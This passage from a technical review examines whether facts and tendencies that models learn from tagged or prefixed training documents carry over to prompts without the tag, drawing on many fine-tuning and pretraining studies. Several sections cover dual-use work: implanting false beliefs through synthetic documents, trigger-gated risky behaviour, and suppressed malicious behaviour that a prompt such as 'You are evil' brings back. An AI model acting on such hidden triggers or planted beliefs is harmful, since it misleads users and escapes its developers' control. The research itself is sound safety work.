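value for Tvedal − [Nα² / (1 + Nα²)] × average value over all N chemists

With a thousand chemists and α = 1, the fraction in brackets is 0.999, so removing the tag removes almost exactly the average. The network therefore attaches what the biographies have in common to the tag and what distinguishes Tvedal to her name. If a tenth of the chemists came from Bergen, the untagged logit for "Bergen" would be about 90% of its tagged value, compared with 50% if Tvedal's were the only biography.

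This is another reason to expect facts and propensities to behave differently. All the biographies are written in a sneering tone, so a linear lookup would attach that tone to the tag even if no polite document contradicted it. It couldn't attach the birthplaces to the tag because they differ from one biography to the next.

Because real MLPs are nonlinear, a unit can stay at zero until its input passes a threshold. A unit could therefore respond only when the tag and Tvedal's name are both present, and a fact stored there would be unavailable without the tag. Training on the biographies neither penalises nor rewards this solution. Attention can also learn to ignore the tag. In the one-layer model of *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), attention learns to suppress irrelevant context while the MLP stores the facts.

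A tag could also act at the last position, after the lookup. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They found individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) that favoured either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. Changing the strength of a single head could make a model give the prompt's answer 88% of the time. If a tag controlled such a head, the network might look up Bergen at "Tvedal" and still not output it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found, across 31 models, that even prose unrelated to the question could substantially change how much a model relied on memorised knowledge.

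### When a fact depends on the text before it

*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a fact can become tied to its context. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on texts that each contained several facts, then asked about the facts one at a time. The models did worse on facts that appeared later in a text, with one measure of answer quality falling by up to 56%. The researchers then put the original preceding text back in front of the question, after checking that it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer almost fully recovered, so the models had stored the facts but could not reach them from the question alone.

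Zhou and colleagues also prove that this can happen after a single training step in a simplified transformer. They assume that one relevant token, such as the subject, and one context token receive nearly all the attention. The step ties the new answer to the combination of the two, so the model gives that answer when both are present. Without the context token, the new answer's score drops below those of older answers the model already linked to the subject. "Bergen" fell below "Oslo" in the same way when only half its logit remained.

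A tag may not have the same effect. In these experiments, each text had its own opening, which could become a cue for the facts in that text alone, whereas a tag shared by a thousand biographies is a poor cue for any one birthplace. The theorem covers one step on one example, so it leaves out the other biographies, which would associate the tag with other answers.

The loss of context also affects the plain model used in the transfer score, because that model too learned Tvedal's birthplace in the middle of a biography and has to answer without the rest of the page. If this lowers the accuracy of both models, the tag is not responsible for the drop. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports an extreme case, in which models memorised untagged biographies almost perfectly but could answer almost no questions about them until the training text included more variation.

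Zhou and colleagues reduced the dependence by 45.2% by adding a training penalty for any difference between the model's prediction after the full text and its prediction after only the last few tokens. The same penalty should increase transfer from tagged biographies, because the last few tokens before "Bergen" would not include the tag. A developer who wanted the model to recall the facts only when the tag is present would need to strengthen the dependence instead.

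### Components that store and components that retrieve

Besides recalling a birthplace, a model might have to work something out from it, such as which dialect Tvedal grew up speaking. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, explain how a newly trained fact can support such an answer. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". Fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo in what they call informative components. Upstream components turn the prompt into a query that activates this link, and downstream components turn Tokyo into Japanese. The model had both the upstream and downstream components before fine-tuning.

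One experiment tested this by freezing layers of OLMo-7b, a 32-layer model, while fine-tuning it on new facts. Each answer's score was its rank among the possible answers, where 0 is best. Some questions required the model to use the new fact in the first step, as with John Doe's city. Others required the new fact in the second step. For example, after learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

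| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Rank when the new fact comes first | Rank when the new fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no learning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the facts themselves perfectly in the first three cases, so it can store a fact in either early or late layers. But the location determines which further questions it can answer. Normal fine-tuning stores the fact in both early and late layers.

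A tagged biography would change the informative components, while the retrieving components would be learned from all the training data, most of it untagged. The retrieving components should work on Tvedal as they do on any other chemist, provided that the untagged prompt produces a query close enough to the one under which the fact was stored. Feng and colleagues note that weight changes in fine-tuning often affect only inputs that point in certain directions. If removing the tag moves the query out of those directions, the change has no effect and the fact can be retrieved only with the tag.

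They also suggest how models acquire the retrieving components. When a model already knows a fact and then meets one of its consequences, it can reduce its loss by learning to draw on the stored fact. If it meets the consequence first, it has no stored fact to draw on. To test this, they invented a rule linking cities to animals, so that a person who "dax" Tokyo also "wug" the tiger, and trained the model on both kinds of statement in different orders. They then taught it "dax" facts about new people and tested it on the matching "wug" statements. It did much better when the original "dax" statements had come before or among the "wug" statements than when all the "wug" statements had come first, although it had learned the training statements equally well in every order.

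In another experiment, researchers isolated the weight change from training on the consequences and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different facts. The average rank of the consequences of those facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, where the weight change came from a model trained on the consequences without the facts, the rank was 8.38. The first weight change therefore contained a method for using stored facts, though it also carried over some memorised answers.

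This suggests one way untagged documents could increase transfer. Suppose the model trains on the tagged biographies and later reads an untagged interview in which one of the chemists speaks in a Bergen accent. It can predict the accent better by using the birthplace it learned under the tag. That training step would then strengthen the route from untagged text to tagged facts, perhaps for the other chemists as well. These experiments didn't use tags, so this is only a prediction. The components also don't explain everything, since a little generalisation remained when the consequences came first, and the effects in OLMo-7b appeared only at certain learning rates.

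A model may also recall a fact that it cannot use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such facts inert. It found that recall was a worse predictor of whether a fact would support new inferences than whether a linear function could read the fact from the model's vectors before fine-tuning. A developer who tests only whether the untagged model recalls the birthplace could therefore overestimate what the model can do with it.

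### Simple solutions in factorised weights

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) examines why gradient descent connects facts to their consequences. In its task, each subject has a fact, such as a city, and a matching consequence, such as a language. The model trains on the facts for every subject but the consequences for only some, then must supply the missing consequences.

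One experiment compared two versions of a one-layer transformer without MLPs. The factorised model, like a standard transformer, passes information from attention through a value matrix and then an output matrix. The non-factorised model replaces the two with a single matrix. Both can represent the same functions, and both reached zero training loss on 80 subjects, of whom only a quarter had their consequences in the training data. Only the factorised model got the missing consequences right.

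Their first theorem describes the solutions that training approaches. Define the margin as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Among the weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the non-factorised model tends towards those with the smallest sum of squared entries. The factorised model favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is low when a few patterns can describe the whole matrix. (For the factorised model, the proof guarantees only a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum.)

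A table with one missing entry shows the difference. Two chemists come from Bergen, and the training data give the dialect of only one.

| | Chemist A | Chemist B |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks the Bergen dialect | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so a model that minimizes it learns nothing about B's dialect. The nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|), which falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where the two columns are identical and one pattern describes both. A preference for a low nuclear norm therefore leads the model to infer B's dialect.

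The second theorem states this for the full task. When a subject's consequence is missing from the training data, the non-factorised model's margin for it over other consequences is exactly zero. The factorised model's margin is at least the smaller of 1 and √(m₁/m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of subjects with and without their consequences in the training data. This bound is positive even if only a few subjects appear with their consequences. In the experiment, there was one such subject for every three without, so the bound is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58.

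The result also holds when the connection makes no sense. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on real and invented pairings, giving the consequences for 20% of the subjects. For the remaining subjects, the table shows the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, where 0 is again the best.

| Model | City and its language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
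|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models were almost perfect on the real pairing, which they probably knew from pre-training. Results on the invented pairings were mixed. Five of the ten candidates were consequences, so a model that had learned only to answer with the right kind of thing, for example a colour when asked for a colour, would average a rank of 2. Several results were close to that or worse. Qwen's 4.55 for wrong languages may be this high because the right ones competed with them.

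For a tag, the theory mainly concerns conclusions drawn from tagged facts. With attention fixed, the logit in the one-layer model is a sum of separate contributions from the subject and the relation. A tag would add the same contribution for every chemist, so removing it could not remove the link between Tvedal and Bergen in either version of the model. If other documents connect birthplaces to dialects, a factorised model that learned Tvedal's birthplace under the tag should also infer her dialect without it. But a model that can only add contributions cannot make an individual fact depend on the tag, so we cannot use the theorem to predict when a deeper network would do so.

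### A constant vector

In some cases fine-tuning makes a much simpler change. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one task, the model learned to choose the risky option in a range of scenarios, and afterwards described itself as risk-seeking. In two others, it learned about a city or a mathematical function referred to only by a codename, such as "City 12345", and could then identify the city or function.

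When the researchers trained the LoRA addition in a single layer, it moved the model's activations along nearly the same line at every token they checked, in both the training data and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then replaced LoRA with one fixed vector, trained and added to the model's activations, which worked as well as LoRA or better on these tasks. They suggest that the model already has a representation of risk, or of London, and that fine-tuning only has to push its activations towards it.

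Training on the tagged biographies could add the same vector to every prompt and still make the model sneer only when the tag is present. Another task from Wang and colleagues shows that this kind of gating is possible. The model had to make risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones when it didn't. They added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still chose correctly on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind.

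The condition came from the prompt. Attention at the last position compares a query vector with a key at each earlier position. The researchers suggest that the added vector shifts the query towards the trigger's key, so that attention picks up information favouring risk only when the trigger is present. When they restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working, which supports this explanation, though they call the evidence preliminary. A tag could determine in the same way whether the model sneers. The training data in this experiment also contained safe choices without the trigger, just as the allowed data contain polite documents.

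The trigger task is weaker evidence about whether knowledge transfers. It tested whether the model could report that it had a trigger, and both LoRA and the fixed vector scored below the original model. Since neither showed transfer, we can't conclude that a constant vector explains transfer in trigger-dependent tasks.

One vector added everywhere also can't hold a thousand different birthplaces. The codename tasks are closer to facts about individuals, and in those tasks the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename. A vector added at "Tvedal" would be present with or without a tag in the prompt, so the knowledge should again transfer. But the researchers chose where to add the vector. They also applied LoRA only to the MLPs, and when they trained it in all layers, the model learned almost nothing it could use outside the codename training tasks.

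In the experiments behind these three explanations, the closest thing to a tag is the trigger, which marked a behaviour rather than a set of facts. The language models had also been trained before the experiments began, so they had already learned to represent names and cities without any tag. A model trained on tagged documents from the start of pre-training learns those representations from tagged and untagged text together, and could encode the same name differently in each.

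## Fine-tuning experiments that remove the prefix at test time

Several research groups have run experiments similar to the one with Tvedal's biographies. They fine-tune a pre-trained model on documents that each begin with a prefix (a tag or sentence), then ask it about the documents' contents without the prefix. Most groups also mask the prefix, meaning the model reads it but the loss covers only the text that follows.

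### Two ways to predict a document better

A model fine-tuned on medical textbooks learns medicine, but it also starts to expect medicine everywhere. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, tried to teach the knowledge without the expectation. Suppose every document x in a collection has a property c, such as being about medicine, that a reader could infer from the text. The probability of the document then splits into two factors:

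p(x) = p(x | c) × p(c)

For N documents, the average log probability is

(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | c) + log p(c)

Fine-tuning can raise this total by increasing either term. The last term is the same for every document, so a model that learns to expect medical topics improves its predictions for the whole collection. Learning a single fact improves predictions only for the few documents that mention it. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect ordinary fine-tuning to shift the model's topic preference early and strongly.

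The proposed remedy is to write the topic c as a prefix and leave the prefix's tokens out of the loss. The loss is then −log p(x | c), with no term for the topic. The biographies with RESTRICTED at the top were trained with this same loss.

A prefix a that has nothing to do with medicine gives a slightly different split:

p(x | a) = p(x | c, a) × p(c | a)

The model still has to learn to expect medicine here, but only after a.

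These equations describe what is left to learn once the model has read the prefix, but we need an experiment to test whether the model can use what it learns when the prefix is missing.

### Medical textbooks behind a prefix

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models on 18 medical textbooks, about 26 million tokens. They tried three prefixes: the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook", a random string of letters and digits, and ten vectors tuned to make the textbooks as probable as possible. They tested every model without its prefix.

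The experiments measured topic preference as the probability the model gave to various topics after the words "The text is about". Ordinary fine-tuning made medicine more likely and other topics generally less so. When training used the topical sentence as a prefix, the probabilities hardly changed, even after several passes through the books. Ordinary fine-tuning also considerably raised the loss on the first few tokens of general web pages, where the model has little context and its predictions depend mostly on its prior. Fine-tuning with any of the three prefixes barely changed this loss.

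Fine-tuning gave the random string a meaning. In one example, the string initially made "CPU" more likely and "bone" less likely, probably because such strings mostly appear in text about computers. After fine-tuning, it made medical words much more likely, just as the topical sentence did. Fine-tuning had this effect only on text that followed the string.

To test knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned on 13 textbooks in sequence, each with its own prefix, and then asked 500 multiple-choice questions about each subject. The table shows the average accuracy after fine-tuning on the last book.

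| Fine-tuning | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary, no prefix | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Topical sentence | 60.5% | 65.2% |
| Random string | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| Tuned vectors | 60.7% | 65.6% |

Every fine-tuning document had a prefix, so removing the tagged documents would leave the original model, whose accuracy of 53.5% is therefore the right floor for the smaller model. The smaller model's transfer score is 7.0/6.8 ≈ 1.03 with the topical sentence and 6.6/6.8 ≈ 0.97 with the random string. With 6,500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points from chance alone, so the differences between the fine-tuned models mean little. The results are also too imprecise to rule out somewhat incomplete transfer.

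Two features of the quiz could make transfer look more complete than it is. Multiple-choice scoring counts only the top answer, which can stay on top after losing half its logit. Each question also followed five worked examples, which may have partly substituted for the prefix by showing the model that the subject was medicine. The loss on the textbooks is more sensitive to partial changes. Beyond roughly the first hundred tokens of a text, the loss fell as much when training included a prefix as when it didn't, although by then the text has also made its subject obvious.

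The transfer score is harder to interpret on a second set of questions, about Wikipedia pages, web text and news, because ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy little or not at all. The smaller model scored 0.390 both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so its transfer score is undefined. The larger model rose from 0.431 to 0.449 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.450 with random strings. This again looks like full transfer, but the gain is very small.

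Zhang and colleagues tested recall and basic understanding of the books' main concepts. They didn't test harder reasoning with the new knowledge, and they note that the effect might differ when training on billions of tokens.

### Why the topic stays with the prefix and the facts do not

If a prefix predicts a feature of the training documents, such as their topic or style, the model can learn to produce that feature mainly after the prefix. Suppose the training documents are medical textbooks and the model initially assigns a 1% probability to a document being medical. The topic then adds −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the loss on each textbook. Once the model assigns a 99% probability to medicine after the prefix, the topic adds only about 0.01, which leaves almost no error to change the model's predictions on text without the prefix.

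The loss on Tvedal's birthplace, Bergen, is 3.9 at the start of training. If a tenth of the chemists on the gossip site came from Bergen, a model using only the tag could do no better than give "Bergen" a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.3. To get a lower loss, it has to use something that distinguishes Tvedal from the other chemists, most likely her name, which is also in the untagged question.

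The result with the random string is harder to explain, because the string predicted nothing about medicine at first. Early training steps must have changed shared weights as well as the model's response to the string. In the two-weight model with α = 1, half of the learned preference would have remained without the prefix, yet the loss on web pages barely changed. One possible reason, based on the linear lookup, is that when many documents share a tag, gradient descent attaches nearly all of what they have in common to that tag.

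Position may also contribute. A textbook's opening words come right after the prefix, when the context contains little else, so α would be large for the topic but probably small for a fact in the middle of a page. The results by position fit this explanation, but nobody varied the distance from the prefix to test it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of the gradient from the training data. In the smaller model before fine-tuning, the gradient norm for the textbooks was 1.93 without a prefix and 1.13 with the topical sentence. After five passes, the prefix-trained model's predictions on general web text had moved less than half as far from the original model's as those of the model trained without the prefix (0.036 against 0.082, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions). The prefix therefore removed a large part of the training signal while the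 quiz scores stayed the same, which suggests that the removed part did not carry much of the knowledge.

### One marker for thousands of documents

The random string worked as a category tag, but that experiment tested only quiz answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model will act on facts it learned from tagged documents. They had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They put the marker DOCTAG in front of each document, masked it, mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages without the marker, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They repeated this for 24 false claims.

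The models usually gave answers consistent with the false claim even when the prompt had no marker, except for some of the most outrageous claims. They also used the claim in tasks that did not mention it and were far removed from the training documents. To test the claim about cakes, the researchers asked for code to control a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense lowered its agreement with the claim only slightly.

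The marker was meant to make models less likely to bring up the false claim in answers to loosely related questions. Models fine-tuned on the false documents alone tended to do this. For example, a model that had learned false claims about an ALS drug might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in web pages reduced this, and adding the masked marker reduced it further, with little effect on how firmly the models held the claim.

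This is the contrast between facts and propensities within a single model. The web pages almost never mention the claim, so the model learns not to bring it up without the marker, but the pages rarely contradict it.

Slocum and colleagues found that including the marker in the loss, instead of masking it, weakened the models' belief in the claims, especially in tests of indirect consequences. They also tried more informative prefixes, such as a summary of the document or a question it might answer, and some of these variants also weakened belief.

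A tendency that training has confined to prompts with a prefix may still be easy to bring back. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. During training, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Without those instructions, the models were very rarely malicious. The prompt "You are evil" easily restored the behaviour, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

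*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied prompts that restore a suppressed behaviour. In two sizes of Qwen2.5 model and for two behaviours, the most effective prompts produced internal activations close to those of the training context. Similarity of activations predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the model's internal state controls the behaviour and that the prefix is only one way to produce that state. An ordinary request might therefore bring out the behaviour without the prefix.

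### A prefix that states the fact

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report what looks like the opposite result, in which the model believed the false facts only when the prefix was present. They wanted one model that would accept any false fact placed in a special slot in its prompt and otherwise behave normally. Each training document followed a prefix stating the fact it was about. For example, an article mourning Jupiter's Great Red Spot followed a prefix stating that the spot had disappeared. The training loss again excluded the prefix. They trained their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on nearly 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts, plus about 29,000 rows of chat.

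They chose the learning rate by looking for gating. All three candidates produced the same level of belief within 64 steps when the false fact was in the prompt. Without it, the results differed:

| Learning rate | Belief with the fact in the prompt | Belief without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | Rose | Stayed at the original model's level |
| 0.00012 | Rose equally | Rose |
| 0.00024 | Rose equally | Rose |

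A prefix that states the fact removes much of the pressure to memorise it. Training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. If the prefix states that Tvedal was born in Bergen, a model that can copy from its prompt might give "Bergen" a probability of 0.9, which leaves a push of 0.1. The tag RESTRICTED raises the probability to 0.1 at best, which leaves a push of at least 0.9. An ordinary category tag therefore leaves about nine times as much pressure to store the fact in the weights, so recall should depend less on whether the tag is present. The DOCTAG results are consistent with this, although those models also saw far more documents about each claim.

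The prefix also lets a model learn a general rule, which is to treat whatever is in the slot as true. Every document trains this rule, while only about 500 documents train any one fact. In Saxe and colleagues' account of competing paths, a model tends to learn the solution that more of the data supports. Sutradhar and Roger's models clearly learned such a rule. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the original model accepted the fact in the prompt without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

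Training still rewards some memorisation, because the documents contain details that a one-sentence prefix leaves out. The article on the Great Red Spot, for instance, gives a date for the storm's disappearance and describes changes to textbooks. Larger steps may have stored more of these details in shared weights after belief in the prompt had levelled off.

The low learning rate alone was not enough. In a separate comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained on the documents without the chat rows. Belief without the fact in the prompt was 0.56 even at the lowest rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones. Many of the chat rows paired ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers, with the slot absent, empty or filled with something irrelevant. These rows taught the model to behave as before unless the prompt contained a relevant fact.

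That is milder opposition than an untagged document that contradicts each fact, and it may have worked because most of the facts were false versions of things Qwen already knew. Preserving the original model's behaviour would also preserve its knowledge that the Great Red Spot still exists, but the original model has no answer about Ingrid Tvedal to preserve.

Some of the belief without the prefix may not be transfer either. Models fine-tuned on one false fact each, with no prefix, scored only 0.10 on the same measure. Such models generally believe their own fact, so the measure presumably includes other false claims. A model that had become more likely to accept any false claim would score highly without having memorised anything. The same doubt applies to the comparison of learning rates.

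Another test did find a general effect of this sort. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original Qwen model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. This rose to 0.343 in models fine-tuned on a single false fact without a prefix, and to 0.116 in the model with facts in the prefix. The prefix and the chat rows together made the increase smaller but did not prevent it.

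### Tags with a record

In the experiments described so far, the tags carried no information about whether their documents were true. A disallowed tag might carry such information if it marks a site that is often wrong. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns less from documents whose tag has often marked false ones.

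The experiment used random aliases for 4,000 famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data contained questions and answers that used only the aliases ("What did xyz do?" "Queen") and, as separate documents, definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings. In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers about that alias, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates while the answers described somebody who had lived in Britain.

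The second stage introduced new aliases and gave only their definitions. Each tag appeared on some of these definitions. This stage had no questions and answers, so it gave no evidence about which definitions to believe. The researchers then asked about the new aliases without a tag in the question.

The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was better at answering questions about aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The researchers call the differences small but significant over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

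The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict the unreliable definitions just as well as the reliable ones when it saw their tag and alias. Yet it used the unreliable definitions less when answering questions. Learning less from the unreliable documents would not explain this partial gating.

The more consistently a tag appeared with true or with false definitions, the more it affected the model's use of them. When half of each tag's definitions were true, the model's use of a definition depended on whether it fitted the other evidence, not on its tag. When the definitions were true for 95% of aliases with the reliable tag and false for 95% of those with the unreliable tag, the model used false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

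Krasheninnikov and colleagues also measured gradient overlap directly. After the first stage, but before the model had trained on the new definitions, they compared the gradient for each definition with the gradients for questions about the same alias. The inner products were larger for definitions with the reliable tag. A training step on those definitions would therefore improve answers to the untagged questions more, as the theory requires. It is less clear why the first stage creates this difference. The researchers suspect the known tendency of small-batch training to align gradients. The effect weakened with larger batches, but the model's general performance also declined.

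The tag seems to act during training, by changing how widely each update generalizes. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations produced by a question, the classifiers could not detect which tag had introduced the alias. The model therefore probably doesn't retrieve a definition's source when answering and use it to determine whether to rely on the definition.

One result does not fit neatly with the others: when asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions carrying a new tag than with those carrying the reliable one. It may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, but the researchers have no explanation, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages into one. In the direct questions about names, the effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the name came last in the definition. This resembles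 Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence nearly vanishes when a fact appears in reverse.

### When the source makes a difference

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rewriting their synthetic documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to plausible invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The models believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, particularly one that gave the model technical descriptions. But that change altered the documents much more than swapping names did, so it's hard to attribute the drop to credibility.

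The experiments differ in at least three ways that could account for this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave one model two tags with opposite records of reliability, so telling them apart reduced its loss. Slocum and colleagues treated every document in a collection the same way, and their fine-tuning data didn't include a less credible source for comparison. A fixed string at the start of every definition is also much easier to detect than the reputations of people and institutions scattered through an article. Finally, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, whereas each alias had only a short definition. That many documents may have raised belief so high that a modest difference between sources could no longer show.

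Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *Formality is Favored* that contrast matters. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving each person two conflicting sets of details in different styles, with five biographies for each set. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions in short, plain statements. Details from newspaper-style biographies were more probable than those from social media posts 60.7% of the time, and more probable than those from novel-style biographies 63.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Even when the test statements imitated a novel, the newspaper version was more probable 64.8% of the time.

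In the next experiment, the biographies began with invented newspaper names. For some people, additional biographies without a source supported the details from one group of newspapers more often than those from the other. For the rest, the training data included only one biography from each group. When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, the model favoured neither group's details about the remaining people. As the support became more lopsided, the model increasingly favoured the group that was supported more often. It could even learn to distinguish two groups that shared a newspaper name and differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

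Both this experiment and the one with aliases gave the model rival sources and evidence about which to believe. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so the model didn't have to choose between sources within the fine-tuning data. Their claims did conflict with what the model had learned in pre-training, so the reconciliation is plausible but untested. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found clear preferences among sources when models could read the conflicting statements side by side in a prompt, but that concerns how a model uses its context rather than what training leaves in the weights, which is the subject of these experiments.

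Even when the two styles directly conflicted, a preference of 60–64% means that the model still chose the less favoured style's details more than a third of the time. A bad reputation is therefore a weak way to keep a source's facts out of untagged answers. Its effect also depends on the rest of the data. Li and colleagues erased the preference for newspaper style by adding biographies that supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed it by making nine out of ten support the novels. If ordinary documents confirmed most of what the gossip site reported, RESTRICTED would become a sign of reliable text, and the model might use the site's other facts more readily.

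## Pretraining experiments with tags and source labels

The models in the fine-tuning experiments had already learned English and a good deal about the world before they were trained on tagged documents. Researchers have to train models from scratch to find out whether tags work differently when they are present from the start of pretraining. Most groups that have done this wanted cleaner output or faster learning. Few tested whether a model could recall a fact found only in tagged documents when the prompt had no tag, so much of the evidence on transfer comes from scores on general tests given without tags.

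### Good and bad sentences

Most later work on tagging unwanted text in pretraining builds on the good and bad markers of Korbak and colleagues. They trained small models (124 million weights) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and studied three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks Python's standard style rules. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the rating determined which marker it got. When the models generated text, Korbak and colleagues started them off with the good marker.

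Text from the plain model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for text written after the good marker. Using the markers throughout pre-training also worked better than adding them late. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers from the start and 0.0018 with markers added halfway through.

The models still tended to produce toxic text when the prompt contained the bad marker. When another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output, the responses got worse over ten rounds without levelling off, although the marker-trained models still did far better than the plain ones.

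Training with markers mostly preserved general ability. Models trained with markers were slightly more accurate than models trained without them at predicting the last word of a passage, and came close to them on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, but were worse at writing working programs. The researchers gave the good marker to only the safest sentences, about 5% of the total. A model that could use only what it had learned from those sentences would have had far less text to learn English from. Given the similar scores, ordinary English must have carried over from the sentences marked bad.

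But English appears after both markers, and nobody checked whether the models could use a fact that occurred only in bad sentences. The researchers said they had not systematically compared the models' capabilities in the two modes. The experiment therefore shows that the markers can gate propensities, but it doesn't test whether they gate knowledge. The filtered models in the same study can't answer that question either. The markers applied to single sentences, but filtering removed whole documents, keeping and repeating roughly the best quarter, so the filtered models lost many harmless sentences too.

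### A warning inside the text

Maini and colleagues insert a warning marker at a random 5% of positions in each harmful passage. The first marker appears after about 20 tokens on average, so the model also learns to predict the opening words of harmful passages before it has seen a marker. It learns to predict the marker too, so the marker's probability can be used to detect harmful text. At each step of writing, a procedure called Safe Beam Search takes several candidate continuations, computes the probability that the marker comes next after each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities.

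The researchers measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, usually after fine-tuning it on harmless school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model pre-trained on raw web text and 43.8% for one pre-trained on only the safest documents. Rewriting harmful documents to explain their dangers, and adding refusals and moral lessons, lowered the rate to 20.0%. Adding the marker as well lowered it to about 8%. When the marker appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. The researchers tried placing the marker at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest rate.

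These tests give the same score to a model that could explain how to make a weapon but refuses and to a model that couldn't explain it, so the marker may have left all of that knowledge in place.

### Web addresses that disappear before the end

Some developers label all their training text, both wanted and unwanted. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining a large current model on documents with readable labels that give each document's type, language, domain and source. A web page's address is a ready-made label of this kind.

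In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a method they call MeCo, which puts each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of pre-training and leaves it out for the last 10%. They did not compute the loss on the domain name. Their main models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on ten standard tests, mostly of general knowledge and common sense, with no domain name in the prompt.

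| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on everything | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90%, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Addresses on the first 90%, none on the last 10% (MeCo) | 56.7 |

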